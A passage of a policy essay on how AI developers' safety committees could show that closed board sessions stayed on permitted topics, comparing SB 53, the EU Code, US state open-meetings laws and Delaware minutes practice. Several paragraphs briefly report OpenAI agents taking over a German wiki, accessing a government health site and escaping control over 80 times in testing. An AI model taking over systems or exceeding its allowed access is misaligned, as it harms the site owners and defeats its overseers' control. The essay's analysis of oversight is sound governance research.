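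In return, signatories must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of approving it. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and supply this information on request. A board's decision to release a model despite a worrying test result could well count as a key decision. The AI Office could then learn what the board decided, though the Code does not require an account of the discussion.

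### From redactions to permitted topics

All three sets of rules cover documents but not meetings. A company could still adopt California's grounds as its list of permitted topics, but they would be too broad in some respects and too narrow in others.

Reasons for removing a passage become too broad when they are used as topics for whole discussions. If "cybersecurity" were a permitted topic, directors could spend an hour discussing whether to hide a break-in from customers and still be on topic. "Public safety" would be even broader, because it would cover almost everything a safety committee discusses. A claim that the directors kept to permitted topics would then be true of nearly every meeting and would tell outsiders almost nothing. A useful list would name the harmful information itself, such as "details of unrepaired weaknesses", and exclude related decisions.

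The list would also omit some subjects with a good claim to secrecy, because SB 53 has no express ground for legal advice or personal matters. The ground for complying with other laws would cover some personal data, but it does not fit attorney-client privilege well, because the privilege allows clients to withhold advice but does not require them to. In the invented meeting with five items, the discussions of the resignation and the legal advice might therefore make the committee's scope claim false.

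The duties to describe, justify and retain would transfer better to a company's board. The board could publish the ground for closing each item to the public, with a short reason, and keep the full record for five years in case a reviewer later obtained access. No law requires it to do this.

One part of SB 53 does involve directors. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses a director of wrongdoing need not be shared with that director. Outsiders can therefore know that a board should be receiving any such reports, but not what the reports contain or whether the directors discussed them.

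### Sorting the example meeting

Each of the five items in the invented meeting mixes information that deserves secrecy with information that does not. One reasonable way to separate the two is as follows.

| Item | Main ground | Could disclose at once | Could disclose later | Should stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results on hacking ability | Hazardous detail | The committee reviewed tests for dangerous capabilities | A summary of the results, when the model is released | Attack methods that still work |
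| Weakness in weight storage | Security weakness | The committee discussed a security matter | The type of flaw, how long it lasted and whether anyone used it, after the repair | Details that would help with a new attack |
| Release date and a rival's plans | Trade secret | The committee discussed commercial plans | The date and the role of the rival's plans, after the release | Usually nothing |
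| Resignation of the head of safety | Personal matters | The departure, once staff know | Safety concerns behind it, without private details | Health, family and similar matters |
| Legal advice on an incident | Legal privilege | The committee took legal advice, and any facts that are safe to publish | The remaining facts, after repairs | The advice, unless the company waives privilege |

Only small parts of the meeting need permanent secrecy. Most of the rest needs it only until an event that an outsider could observe or an auditor could confirm, such as a release or a repair. A company could record that event next to each item at the time of the meeting, which would make it harder to invent a new reason for secrecy later.

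This approach may not cover the test results. SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments when a large developer releases a model, but the company might never release this one. It might still use the model internally, and the model could escape or be stolen. For internal use, the company would have to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The state's public-records law does not apply to those reports, so officials would learn something about the danger but the public might not.

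The rival's plans are the most likely source of disagreement. After the release, the rival gains little from knowing that directors discussed its launch date. The company might still want to hide the discussion if the directors had agreed to consider only safety, since it could suggest that they broke that rule. But this reason fits none of the six grounds. Directors could more fairly ask the company to leave out who argued for what, so that they can speak frankly.

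### Can harmless fragments reveal a secret?

Companies can defend much broader secrecy by arguing that a reader may combine facts that are harmless on their own. Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that the CIA could withhold seemingly trivial details because a foreign intelligence service might piece them together.

The argument applies to board meetings too. Suppose a developer published the categories discussed at each meeting within a day of the meeting. If a release had followed every meeting on "commercial plans" by about three weeks, a rival could predict the next release. Job advertisements, purchases of computing power and staff travel could make the prediction more precise. AI systems make this kind of analysis easier, so the danger is probably greater than it was when the courts first accepted the theory.

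The argument could be used to withhold almost anything, since almost any fact could be harmful in combination with some other fact. An outsider cannot show that a particular combination is harmless without knowing the secret. A company usually faces few consequences for withholding too much, but it may lose customers or be sued if it discloses too much. Its staff will therefore tend to claim too much secrecy even if they are acting in good faith.

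OpenAI's record gives some support to this suspicion. The company reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). It has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. Australia's prime minister also complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to report an agent's access to a government health site (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Slow investigation could also explain these delays, so neither proves that OpenAI relied on a bad argument for secrecy. Still, it is hard to see how months of silence about the wiki takeover, which had already happened, protected anyone except the company.

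The executive order on classification offers a reasonable compromise. It lets an official classify a collection of unclassified facts only if the combination reveals something additional that itself meets the test for classification. A company could accept the same burden by agreeing to tell an auditor which secret the fragments would reveal, and how, or else disclose the fragments. In the release-date example, the company could address the concern by publishing its categories once a year instead of hiding them permanently.

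The mosaic theory is weakest as a reason to refuse a bare confirmation of the scope claim. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If outsiders were already 99% sure that the committee had kept to its list, the answer would carry only about 0.08 bits on average (−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01). A "no" would reveal much more than a "yes", but it still would not identify the forbidden topic. A company can reasonably worry about publishing agendas and still have little reason to refuse this confirmation.

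### California's dispute with OpenAI over redactions

The California Attorney General's lawsuit of November 2026 shows how these arguments work when a regulator asks for information. After the office announced a subpoena at the end of September, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state sued less than seven weeks later.

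The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The California Attorney General says that, apart from public material, the company handed over only redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, with general descriptions of selected incidents.

OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so, and that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory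 has identified. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations.

OpenAI's reply does not explain the redactions, so outsiders can't judge them individually. But the complaint describes the messages as external, which means someone outside OpenAI had already received them. A trade-secret claim over the messages would be weak unless the recipients had promised confidentiality. A security claim might be stronger, since a message to a victim could describe a flaw in the victim's systems that still needed repair. That would be a good reason to withhold the passage from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an investigator who could agree to protect it.

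OpenAI could answer that information given to a regulator may not stay private. The figure of 80 incidents became widely known because the Attorney General put it in a public complaint. The company also faced an investigation that could lead to penalties, so its lawyers had ordinary reasons to limit what it volunteered. These concerns are understandable, but they are about legal exposure. A bare count of incidents would be of little use to a thief or a competitor, and none of the six grounds clearly covers it.

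### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni over their handling of sensitive information. Their case raises the same problem inside the company, where employees must decide what they may share. In the note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The leaders denied that the dismissals were a response to safety concerns.

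The researchers' accounts suggest that the three cases were quite different. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave him was his communication with METR, which he defended by saying that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to Global News, the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

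Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as the reason for firing her. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says she explained that she had the access for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove it. She said she then accidentally opened a confidential email and told the executive shortly afterwards. All three researchers also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns with OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

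OpenAI may have had a good reason to object. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could help an attacker. If Balesni or Korbak had shared such details without permission, the security ground would support the company's objection even if their motives were good. But "sensitive information" covers much more than the six grounds, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken.

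The company also said that it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normally a good reason for silence, but weaker here because the people whose privacy it mainly protects have described their cases in public. OpenAI may still need to protect the executive whose email Wang opened, or colleagues who gave evidence, but it could probably name the policies without exposing them.

Employees who believe their company claims too much secrecy have few safe places to take the dispute. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI whom Nolan quotes, says California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press, a limit he thinks is probably right. SB 53 follows the same pattern for staff who manage the most serious risks, and federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially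 report suspected lawbreaking to an official or a lawyer. A researcher who sends the same material to METR without permission may have no protection, even if METR would understand it better.

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and the Safety and Security Committee, among others, so the committee has presumably received at least one argument about where confidentiality should end. OpenAI has not said whether the committee discussed it.

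## How do public bodies show that a closed session kept to permitted topics?

The two main methods in American public bodies are to have members vouch that they kept to permitted topics, and to keep a secret record that a judge or another official can inspect if someone complains. Virginia relies on the members' word, Iowa and Illinois require recordings, and Texas and the federal government use a mixture. Recordings are the stronger check. In Illinois, where a state official can listen to them, the Attorney General has repeatedly found that a body discussed topics it was not allowed to discuss in private. But these checks depend on laws that do not cover AI developers, and a company could reproduce only some of the checks by agreement.

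### Virginia: members vouch for the meeting

Public bodies in Virginia must begin and end a closed meeting in open session. The Code of Virginia's *Closed meetings procedures; certification of proceedings* requires the members to vote in an open meeting on a motion that identifies the subject, states the purpose and cites the exemption that allows them to meet privately. A general reference to the subject or the exemptions is not enough, and the minutes of the open meeting must set out the motion in detail. In private, the members may discuss only the exempt matters identified in the motion.

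Immediately after the closed session, the members return to the open meeting and take a recorded vote to certify that, to the best of each member's knowledge, they discussed only exempt matters that the motion had identified. A member who believes the discussion went beyond those matters must say so before the vote and explain how, and the minutes record the statement.

This certificate is slightly stricter than the scope claim because the members certify that everything they discussed was both permitted and announced in the motion (D ⊆ P ∩ A, where A is the set of announced matters). A council that announced that it would discuss a lawsuit and then discussed a land purchase would break the rule, even if it could have closed the meeting for either.

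If the invented safety committee followed this procedure, its motion would name the five items, and the ten minutes on the hostile newspaper article would depart from it. A single director who objected could put that on the public record. But if all the directors thought the digression was harmless, or had forgotten it, they would certify the meeting in good faith. An outsider would have no record to check, because Virginia does not require public bodies to keep minutes of closed meetings or to publish any they do keep.

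The certificate also has limited legal force. If most of the members present refuse to certify, the meeting remains valid and confidential for any matters discussed within the rules. The vote and any dissenting statement can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The procedure therefore works mainly by making members commit themselves publicly, by name. This is more useful on a divided board, where someone has a motive to object, than on a united one.

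### The federal government: a lawyer's opinion and a transcript

The U.S. Sunshine Act also requires agencies to involve a lawyer and keep a record when they close a meeting. A majority of an agency's entire membership must vote to close it. Within a day of the vote, the agency must normally publish each member's vote, a full written explanation of the closure, and a list of the people it expects to attend. It must usually announce the meeting's time, place and subject a week ahead.

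The agency's chief legal officer must also certify publicly that, in their opinion, the agency may close the meeting, and state which exemptions apply. Unlike Virginia's certificate, this one covers only the decision to close the meeting, not what the members said in it. A lawyer could be right about all five items on the safety committee's agenda without knowing about the newspaper article.

The agency must keep a complete transcript or recording of the closed session. For meetings closed on certain grounds, such as legal proceedings or reports on banks, it may keep minutes instead, but these must describe every matter discussed and every view expressed. The agency must promptly publish the record, except for passages it decides it may withhold, and keep the full version for at least two years.

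Any person may sue, normally within 60 days of the meeting. The agency has to justify what it did, which helps challengers, who have not heard the discussion. The judge may inspect the record privately (in camera review) and order the agency to publish any part that it had no right to withhold. Of the methods now in law, this comes closest to confirming what a private discussion covered without making it public, because a trusted outsider can read the whole record while the public learns only the ruling and any passages that were wrongly withheld.

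### Texas: an agenda or a recording

Under the Texas Government Code's *Open Meetings* chapter, the presiding officer publicly announces the closed meeting and identifies the section of the law that allows it. The body then either records the session or keeps a certified agenda. The agenda lists the subject of each deliberation, any further action, and the times the meeting began and ended. The presiding officer certifies that the agenda is a true and correct record.

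The only evidence that a certified agenda is complete is the word of the person who ran the meeting. If the safety committee's chair left the newspaper article off the agenda, a judge who inspected the agenda would find five permitted topics. A recording would include the discussion of the article. A body with something to hide can therefore easily avoid the stronger check by keeping a certified agenda instead of a recording.

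Texas requires neither record when a body consults its lawyer privately. Guidance in the City of Anna's *Closed Meeting citations* warns that a body may not close a meeting on this ground and then discuss other matters, including general policy unrelated to legal advice. But a body could do so without leaving a record for a judge to inspect.

Texas backs its rules with criminal penalties. A member who knowingly takes part in an unlawful closed meeting faces a fine of $100 to $500, one to six months in jail, or both. A member who reasonably relied on a written opinion from the body's own lawyer has a defense. Taking part in a closed meeting while knowing that nobody is keeping an agenda or making a recording is a Class C misdemeanor. Knowingly leaking the record of a lawful closed meeting is a more serious Class B misdemeanor, and the leaker may also have to pay damages.

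### Iowa and Illinois: sealed recordings

Iowa requires public bodies to make an audio recording of the whole closed session and take detailed minutes of all discussion. Under the version of the law that FindLaw published as current in January 2024, either two-thirds of a body's members or all the members present must vote to close a session. The body may then discuss only business directly related to the reason it announced. It must seal the minutes and the recording and keep them for at least a year.

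If someone sues to enforce the law, a judge can order the body to unseal the records, and can then examine them in private. The judge decides whether to show the challenger any part, weighing the harm disclosure would do to the public interest against that part's value as evidence. The challenger could therefore win without hearing the full recording.

The Iowa Attorney General's *Are Closed Sessions Confidential?* (2004) advises that releasing the tapes and minutes of a closed session requires a court order. Iowa's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, can examine these records without a court order if they are relevant to an investigation and the information is not reasonably available elsewhere. The ombudsman must keep them confidential.

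Illinois has a similar recording rule and an official with a more direct role in enforcing it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Minutes; right to speak* requires written minutes and an audio or video recording of every closed meeting. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Illinois Compiled Statutes*, anyone who suspects a violation can ask the Public Access Counselor in the Attorney General's office to review it. The Counselor has the same right as a judge to examine the recording but may not show it to the person who complained. The public body has seven working days to hand over the records the Counselor requests. The Attorney General can then issue a binding opinion, normally within 60 days, which the losing side can challenge in court.

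The body may destroy the recording before the deadline for some complaints has passed. It may do so after 18 months if it has approved both the destruction and the written minutes. But a person who could not reasonably have discovered a violation sooner may complain about it up to two years after the meeting, plus 60 days. Someone who discovered a violation 20 months after the meeting could still complain in time, but the best evidence might already be gone.

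The states also differ on when the records become public. In Iowa, the recording of a discussion about buying land becomes available once the purchase is complete. A public hospital there must release its discussions of marketing strategy once disclosure would no longer hurt its competitive position. Illinois bodies must review their closed minutes every six months and announce whether the minutes still need to be confidential. Texas allows public inspection only under a court order, and Virginia's procedure sets no date for releasing closed minutes.

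### Which claims each law supports

The five laws compare as follows. Each entry identifies the person or record that an outsider would have to rely on.

| Law | Scope claim | Completeness claim | Integrity claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The members, in a recorded vote after the meeting | No support, because minutes are optional | No support |
| Federal | A judge, if someone sues; the chief legal officer vouches only for the decision to close | A transcript or recording, or detailed minutes on some grounds | The agency, which must keep the record for at least two years |
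| Texas | A judge, if someone sues | A recording, or an agenda certified by the presiding officer | The body, which must keep the record for at least two years |
| Iowa | A judge, if someone sues, or the ombudsman in an investigation | A full audio recording and detailed minutes | The body, which must seal both and keep them for at least a year |
| Illinois | The Attorney General, after a complaint, or a judge, if someone sues | A full audio or video recording and written minutes | The body, which must keep the recording for at least 18 months |

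The laws are weakest at protecting the integrity of the record. All four that require a record leave it with the body that made it, and requiring a body to keep a recording does not show whether anyone has edited it. In Illinois, elected officials may listen to a recording only at the body's main office or official storage location, with another person present, and nobody may remove it without a vote of the body or a court order. These rules make tampering harder for a single official, but not for a majority of the body.

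Keeping both minutes and a recording also makes tampering easier to detect. Someone who cut the discussion of the newspaper article from the safety committee's recording would have to remove it from the minutes too, or a reviewer could notice the mismatch.

### What reviewers have found in Illinois

Illinois has the clearest published evidence that this kind of review catches violations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Index of Open Meetings Act Binding Opinions From 2010 to Present* (2026), updated in June, lists 20 opinions on what public bodies discussed in closed session. Fourteen have titles describing a discussion as improper. Some of the other six also found violations, though their titles are neutral.

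The bodies usually had a real exemption but applied it too broadly, to a related subject. Illinois Lawyer Now's *PAC Finds City Council in Violation of OMA for Closed Session Discussions* (2026) describes a council that met privately about renovating its city hall or building a new one. The council relied on the exemption for buying or leasing property, arguing that it had discussed whether it needed to buy land and which sites were available. The Attorney General's office found a violation. In 2022 it had rejected the same exemption for a discussion of a new school.

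The exemption for lawsuits causes similar trouble. It applies only if someone has filed a case or the body finds that one is probable or imminent, and the body must record the basis for that finding. ZRFM Law's *Attorney General Finds Village Violated Open Meetings Act* describes a village that discussed a bond sale in closed session because someone might sue over it. The Attorney General decided that the possibility of a lawsuit was not enough and told the village to publish the part of its recording about the bond sale, though the rest could stay secret.

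Other bodies held closed discussions on subjects with no obvious good reason for secrecy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Public Access Opinion 23-016* (2023), the school board in Yorkville improperly used a closed session to discuss removing a book from the curriculum. The index also lists improper discussions of a hiring freeze, a police services contract and overdue loans.

These opinions show that public bodies stray from permitted topics even when they know that the session is being recorded, or should be, but not how often this happens. The Attorney General reviews only meetings that someone complains about, and can settle a complaint without a binding opinion. Illinois has thousands of local public bodies, so 20 opinions in 16 years could mean that violations are rare or that few people notice them. The index does not identify which opinions relied on a recording.

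People can agree on what a council said and still disagree about whether the law allowed it, so a recording does not settle every dispute. In February 2017, Bloomington's city council used the lawsuit exemption to discuss ending an agreement with the neighboring town of Normal. The county's chief prosecutor asked for a review, and the Illinois Attorney General concluded that the council had broken the law. A trial court overturned that opinion in 2019, and the Illinois Appellate Court restored it in 2021, four years after the meeting (*City of Bloomington v. Raoul*).

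The recording rule also works only if the body makes the recording. Justia's *Board of Education of Springfield School District No. 186 v. Attorney General* summarizes a dispute over a separation agreement that school board members signed in closed session. The Attorney General found that the board had failed to make and keep recordings of its closed sessions. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the board in 2017 on other points, but the Attorney General's index does not mark the finding about recordings as overturned. A reviewer can establish that a recording is missing but may never learn what was said in the session.

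Violating the Illinois law is a Class C misdemeanor, the state's lowest class of misdemeanor. A binding opinion usually makes a body correct the violation or publish something it wanted to keep private, but it is not a conviction. A court can also cancel a final action that a body took unlawfully in a closed meeting.

Federal courts have been more lenient. The Sunshine Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1976, covers about 50 agencies, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies work. The Conference's guide to the act reports that no court has ever reversed an agency's action because of a violation. A successful challenger can expect access to the transcript, an order against future violations and perhaps legal fees. An agency that has already acted therefore risks embarrassment more than having its decision reversed.

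A case from Iowa shows that a discussion can stop being exempt partway through. The Cedar Rapids city council closed its interview with an applicant for city clerk. Iowa allows this if the applicant requests it and closure is necessary to prevent needless and irreparable injury to their reputation. A trial judge dismissed a lawsuit over the interview, but the appeal court held that the council should have reopened the session once it had judged that no such injury would occur. A lawyer's certificate signed before the interview could not have revealed this problem.

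### The same question with and without a recording

Two disputes about staff pay and jobs show what a recording adds. Illinois and Virginia both allow a public body to discuss particular employees in private, but not staff in general. In each state, a reviewer had to decide whether a closed discussion was about particular employees.

In the Illinois case, the board of Western Illinois University met in closed session on 28 June 2018, and the president of the university's union chapter complained that it had discussed whole classes of employees. The Attorney General agreed in an opinion issued on 2 October. JD Supra's *Illinois Open Meetings Act* reports that the Attorney General relied largely on the recording, which showed that the board had talked about the budget and personnel in general, with no significant discussion of specific employees.

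In the Virginia case, the Isle of Wight County school board held a closed session in February 2020 and then voted publicly on "Teacher Salary Step Adjustments". A resident asked the state's Freedom of Information Advisory Council whether the board could discuss these adjustments privately. The council explained in *AO-01-20* (2020) that the board could have privately discussed whether a particular teacher had earned a raise, but not the size of the raise for everyone. It concluded that there was "not enough information" to tell which of these the board had discussed.

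The comparison is slightly unfair to Virginia, because the Council's staff based their opinion solely on the letter and its attachments and, unlike the Illinois Counselor, could not demand records. In a lawsuit, a judge could have heard from the members themselves, but would then have depended on their memories and honesty. The main witnesses would have been the members who strayed from the permitted topics.

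Council staff could still find faults in the public paperwork. The minutes of the February meeting omitted the subject, purpose and exemption, all of which the law requires. Without recordings, an outsider can see that a motion is missing or too vague, or that a member has dissented. But if the motion is in order and all the members certify the meeting, the outsider cannot tell whether the discussion drifted from one teacher's raise to everyone's.

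Virginia's method could also have missed Western Illinois University's violation. The board members might have sincerely believed that discussing layoffs counted as discussing employees, and certified the session. The certificate reflects only what members know and are willing to admit, and it depends on how they understand the rule.

### Discussions outside the meeting

Even a perfect recording covers only the meeting. Directors who want to discuss a forbidden topic can call each other the night before, so the laws have to define "meeting" broadly enough to discourage such calls.

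Illinois counts any live exchange about public business among a majority of a quorum as a meeting, including by email or instant message. On a nine-member board, five members make a quorum, so three are enough for a meeting. Texas normally requires a full quorum but makes it an offense for members to knowingly evade the rule through a chain of smaller conversations. Either definition would be strict for a safety committee of three directors, because two of them would make a quorum and any private conversation between them about the committee's business could count as a meeting.

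Federal law allows more business to be done outside formal meetings. The Administrative Conference's guide cites a 1984 Supreme Court decision that the Sunshine Act does not cover gatherings where agency members only receive information. Courts have also allowed agencies to decide matters by circulating papers and collecting written votes. A Delaware company's board can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing. So if a company promised only to record its board meetings, its directors could keep the promise and still settle the most sensitive questions outside those meetings.

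To claim credibly that its record of committee discussions is complete, a company would therefore have to cover these other channels. It could require directors to report, at the next recorded meeting, any substantive conversations they had about committee business. That would still rely on their honesty, but a director who concealed a conversation would be breaking a clear rule.

### What list could a company borrow?

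A public body has a statutory list of permitted topics, an official or court that can enforce it, and people with a legal right to complain. An AI developer has none of these by default. The list is the easiest of the three to supply, but a company could not simply copy a public body's list.

Virginia's list, for example, gave more than 50 permitted purposes in the version in force until September 2026, according to the Code of Virginia. That version would cover at least three of the invented committee's five items: the weakness in weight storage, the resignation and the legal advice. The test results might qualify as a specific cybersecurity threat. The release date probably would not fit, because Virginia protects commercial plans mainly for particular bodies, such as university hospitals. The Sunshine Act's exemption for commercial information also fits the release date poorly, because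 it covers information that an agency obtains from someone else.

AI developers can learn more from how these lists are written than from the topics on them. Many entries allow a closed session on a topic only when discussing it openly would cause a specific harm. Virginia, for example, lets a public body discuss a land purchase in private only if an open discussion would weaken its bargaining position. It also lets a body receive legal advice on specific matters in private, but a lawyer's presence alone is not enough to close the session. A developer's list could likewise allow private discussion of unrepaired security weaknesses only where disclosure would help an attacker.

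Boards would probably object that such a list leaves out candor, the reason for confidentiality they care about most. Federal agencies have a general protection for internal deliberation when someone requests their documents, but the Sunshine Act deliberately omits it for meetings. In a 1989 case under a similar law, a federal court refused to let a commission close a meeting just to make discussion more candid. A company's list could not include "frank discussion" either, because that would cover every meeting. The company could instead apply the list only to subjects and keep who said what confidential.

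### Who could enforce the list?

A company's charter could list the permitted topics and require closed sessions to be recorded and certified. These rules would be harder to change than a board policy, because directors generally need stockholders' approval to amend a charter. Similarly, Texas does not let a public body close a meeting that its own charter requires to be open. But a company's charter is enforceable mainly by stockholders, and at a developer whose founders or parent organization hold most of the votes, the people with the most power to object may be those who chose the directors. Members of the public could read the charter's rules but would gain no right to sue over them.

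A contract could give an auditor, a large customer or a government agency an enforceable right to inspect the recordings, and could state exactly what the inspector may disclose. But the contract would last only as long as both sides wanted it, so a company that disliked a finding might decline to renew.

A settlement with a state attorney general would come closest to the Illinois system because it would create a public enforcer that the company does not pay and cannot dismiss. California's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI shows that an attorney general can obtain governance terms that no statute requires, such as the quarterly meetings and the reasons rule. A future agreement could add a list of permitted topics, a duty to record the Safety and Security Committee's closed sessions, and a right for the Attorney General's office to listen to the recordings after a credible complaint. No known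 agreement includes such terms. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives the two sides an occasion to negotiate them, but it makes OpenAI less likely to trust that office with recordings.

None of these agreements could protect a recording as fully as Illinois law does. In Illinois, litigants generally cannot obtain the recording of a closed meeting unless the public body consents or the case is about the open-meetings law itself. A judge can also remove legally privileged advice from the recording before the parties receive it. A company and an attorney general can agree to keep a recording confidential, but their agreement does not bind a shareholder or competitor who later sues the company and demands it as evidence. The company's lawyers would therefore have a serious reason to advise against recording meetings.

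The company could reduce this risk by switching off the recorder during legal advice, as in Texas, but outsiders could not then check that part of the meeting. It could also keep recordings for only a limited period. Several of these laws require 12 to 24 months, which may be too short because a dangerous decision about a model might not come to light until years later. The five years that California sets for unredacted safety documents would be safer.

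A legislature could solve the problem by giving recordings of safety committee meetings the same protection as those of public bodies. Texas already applies its whole open-meetings chapter to some private organizations, including some nonprofit water companies and certain property owners' associations, some of them corporations, in and around its largest counties. But most of these associations resemble local governments, because membership is compulsory and they can charge members fees based on the taxable value of their property. An AI developer has no such power over the public, so supporters of a similar law would need a different argument, probably based on how much harm a bad decision could cause.

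### Who would complain?

Public reviewers mostly wait for complaints, and complainants need a reason to be suspicious. The union leader in Illinois and the resident in Virginia both knew that a closed session had taken place and roughly what it was about, because public bodies have to announce both. Nobody outside an AI developer would normally know that its safety committee had met.

The company could publish the date of each closed session and the ground for closing each item, and let anyone complain to the reviewer. Staff who brief the committee would be the most useful complainants, at least for the part they attend, because they could notice when a published ground did not match what they had presented.

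Routine review would avoid the need for complaints. A committee that met for two hours every month would produce only 24 hours of recordings a year, so one reviewer could listen to all of them. Sampling would save time but miss more violations. If the committee strayed from permitted topics in one of its 12 meetings and the reviewer chose three at random, the chance of including that meeting would be 25%. If it strayed in three of the 12, the chance of including at least one of them would be about 62% (1 − 84/220).

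A company that was not ready to record its meetings could adopt Virginia's procedure without any new law. The committees that the White House Accord calls for could do so at their first meetings in January 2027, by publishing a motion beforehand and a certificate with each director's vote afterwards. Virginia requires a member who objects to say publicly how the session departed from the permitted topics. A company director who did this without permission might breach the duty of confidentiality, so the board would have to authorize such statements in advance.

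## What do a company's minutes show, and who may read them?

Even companies that would never record a board meeting keep minutes of it, and stockholders of a Delaware company can sometimes go to court to read them. Minutes are good evidence that a board discussed a subject, but they can't be relied on to cover everything it discussed, because a company officer writes them and the directors approve them.

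### How a company writes its minutes

Delaware's corporation law requires each corporation to make an officer responsible for recording board meetings. This is usually the corporate secretary, who is often a company lawyer. The secretary or a deputy takes notes, writes a draft and collects comments, and the board or committee normally approves the text at its next meeting. If a committee meets quarterly, its minutes may not become final until three months after the discussion. Many secretaries then discard their notes and drafts, leaving the minutes as the only written account of the conversation.

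Minutes usually list who attended, who gave presentations, which documents the directors received and what they decided. They customarily leave out who argued for what, partly so that directors can speak candidly and partly because an opponent in a lawsuit may read them. Renck (2026), in *Another "Minute About Minutes"*, advises boards to treat the agenda, briefing papers and minutes as possible evidence in a future trial. He also suggests matching the level of detail to the importance of the subject, so that a merger does not get less space than a minor matter.

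Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues say in *AI Can Draft Board Minutes* that even when software writes the first draft, the secretary should revise it and adopt it as "accurate, complete, and fit for purpose". In ordinary practice, this is the closest anyone comes to claiming that the minutes are complete, and the secretary works for the company.

Secretaries commonly put legal advice in its own paragraph or annex under a heading such as "privileged and confidential", so that the company can black it out before showing the minutes to anyone else. Others write only that counsel advised the board on a named subject. Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend that only the people at the meeting, and others covered by the privilege, see the privileged material.

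A passage in the minutes is not legally privileged just because it appears under a heading that says so. Suppose a committee discusses legal advice about an incident, then turns to how it should answer a hostile newspaper article. The secretary might put both discussions under the same "privileged" heading, and an outsider would see a single redacted block. A judge could inspect the passage privately, but only if someone had sued and challenged the claim of privilege.

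### Two entries for one discussion

Suppose that the invented committee met from 10:00 to 12:00 and began with the test results on hacking ability. A short minute might read:

> The Committee received an update on model evaluations. Discussion followed.

A fuller minute of the same discussion might read:

> 10:00–10:35. The head of evaluations presented the results of cyber tests on the unreleased model (slides 4–19, attached). Directors asked whether the tests had used a version without safeguards. The Committee asked management to repeat two tests and report the results by 12 March.

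Both entries describe a permitted topic, but a reader can check almost nothing in the short one. "Model evaluations" could cover a dangerous capability, a marketing comparison with a rival or the cost of testing. A reader with access could compare the fuller entry's description with the slides, ask the head of evaluations to confirm having given the presentation, and check whether a report existed by 12 March.

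The times help too. If a two-hour meeting had no breaks and its five timed entries add up to 110 minutes, a reader can ask what happened in the other ten. In this case, the directors spent them on the newspaper article. But the secretary could hide the gap by adding two minutes to each entry, and nothing else in the record would reveal the change.

Courts already compare minutes with other documents in this way. In a dispute involving Odfjell Terminals, directors gave conflicting testimony about whether their board had discussed certain matters. According to Renck, the Delaware court settled one of these conflicts in August 2026. The subject was on the agenda and had its own slide, and the meeting had lasted two days, so the judge thought it unlikely that the board had skipped an entire section. This method works for planned subjects but not for digressions, which have no agenda item or slide.

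### Who can demand to read them?

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives stockholders a right to inspect a company's books and records. It sets no minimum holding, so even a small pension fund with no director on the board can use it. The stockholder must send a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose. The demand must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, to order the inspection.

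Stockholders can lose if they make a demand incorrectly. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes FloSports stockholders who made three demands and lost because they had not met the statute's procedural requirements.

A proper purpose is one reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder. Valuing shares and investigating possible mismanagement qualify. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) lists mere curiosity, a fishing expedition and disagreement with a board's decision among the purposes that do not qualify.

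A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must also show a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which Delaware courts describe as the lowest burden of proof in the state's law. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) discusses two rulings from 2025 that kept it low. In a case about Amazon, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that lawsuits and investigations can supply a credible basis before their merits are decided, provided they have advanced beyond untested allegations. In a case about Paramount, the Court of Chancery held that news articles from reputable publications will generally be reliable enough to consider, even if they rely on anonymous sources. On appeal in the Paramount case, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two in March 2026 that, in exceptional circumstances, a judge may also consider evidence that emerged after the stockholder's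 demand (Rosenello and Brown, *Hindsight Is 20/20*, 2026).

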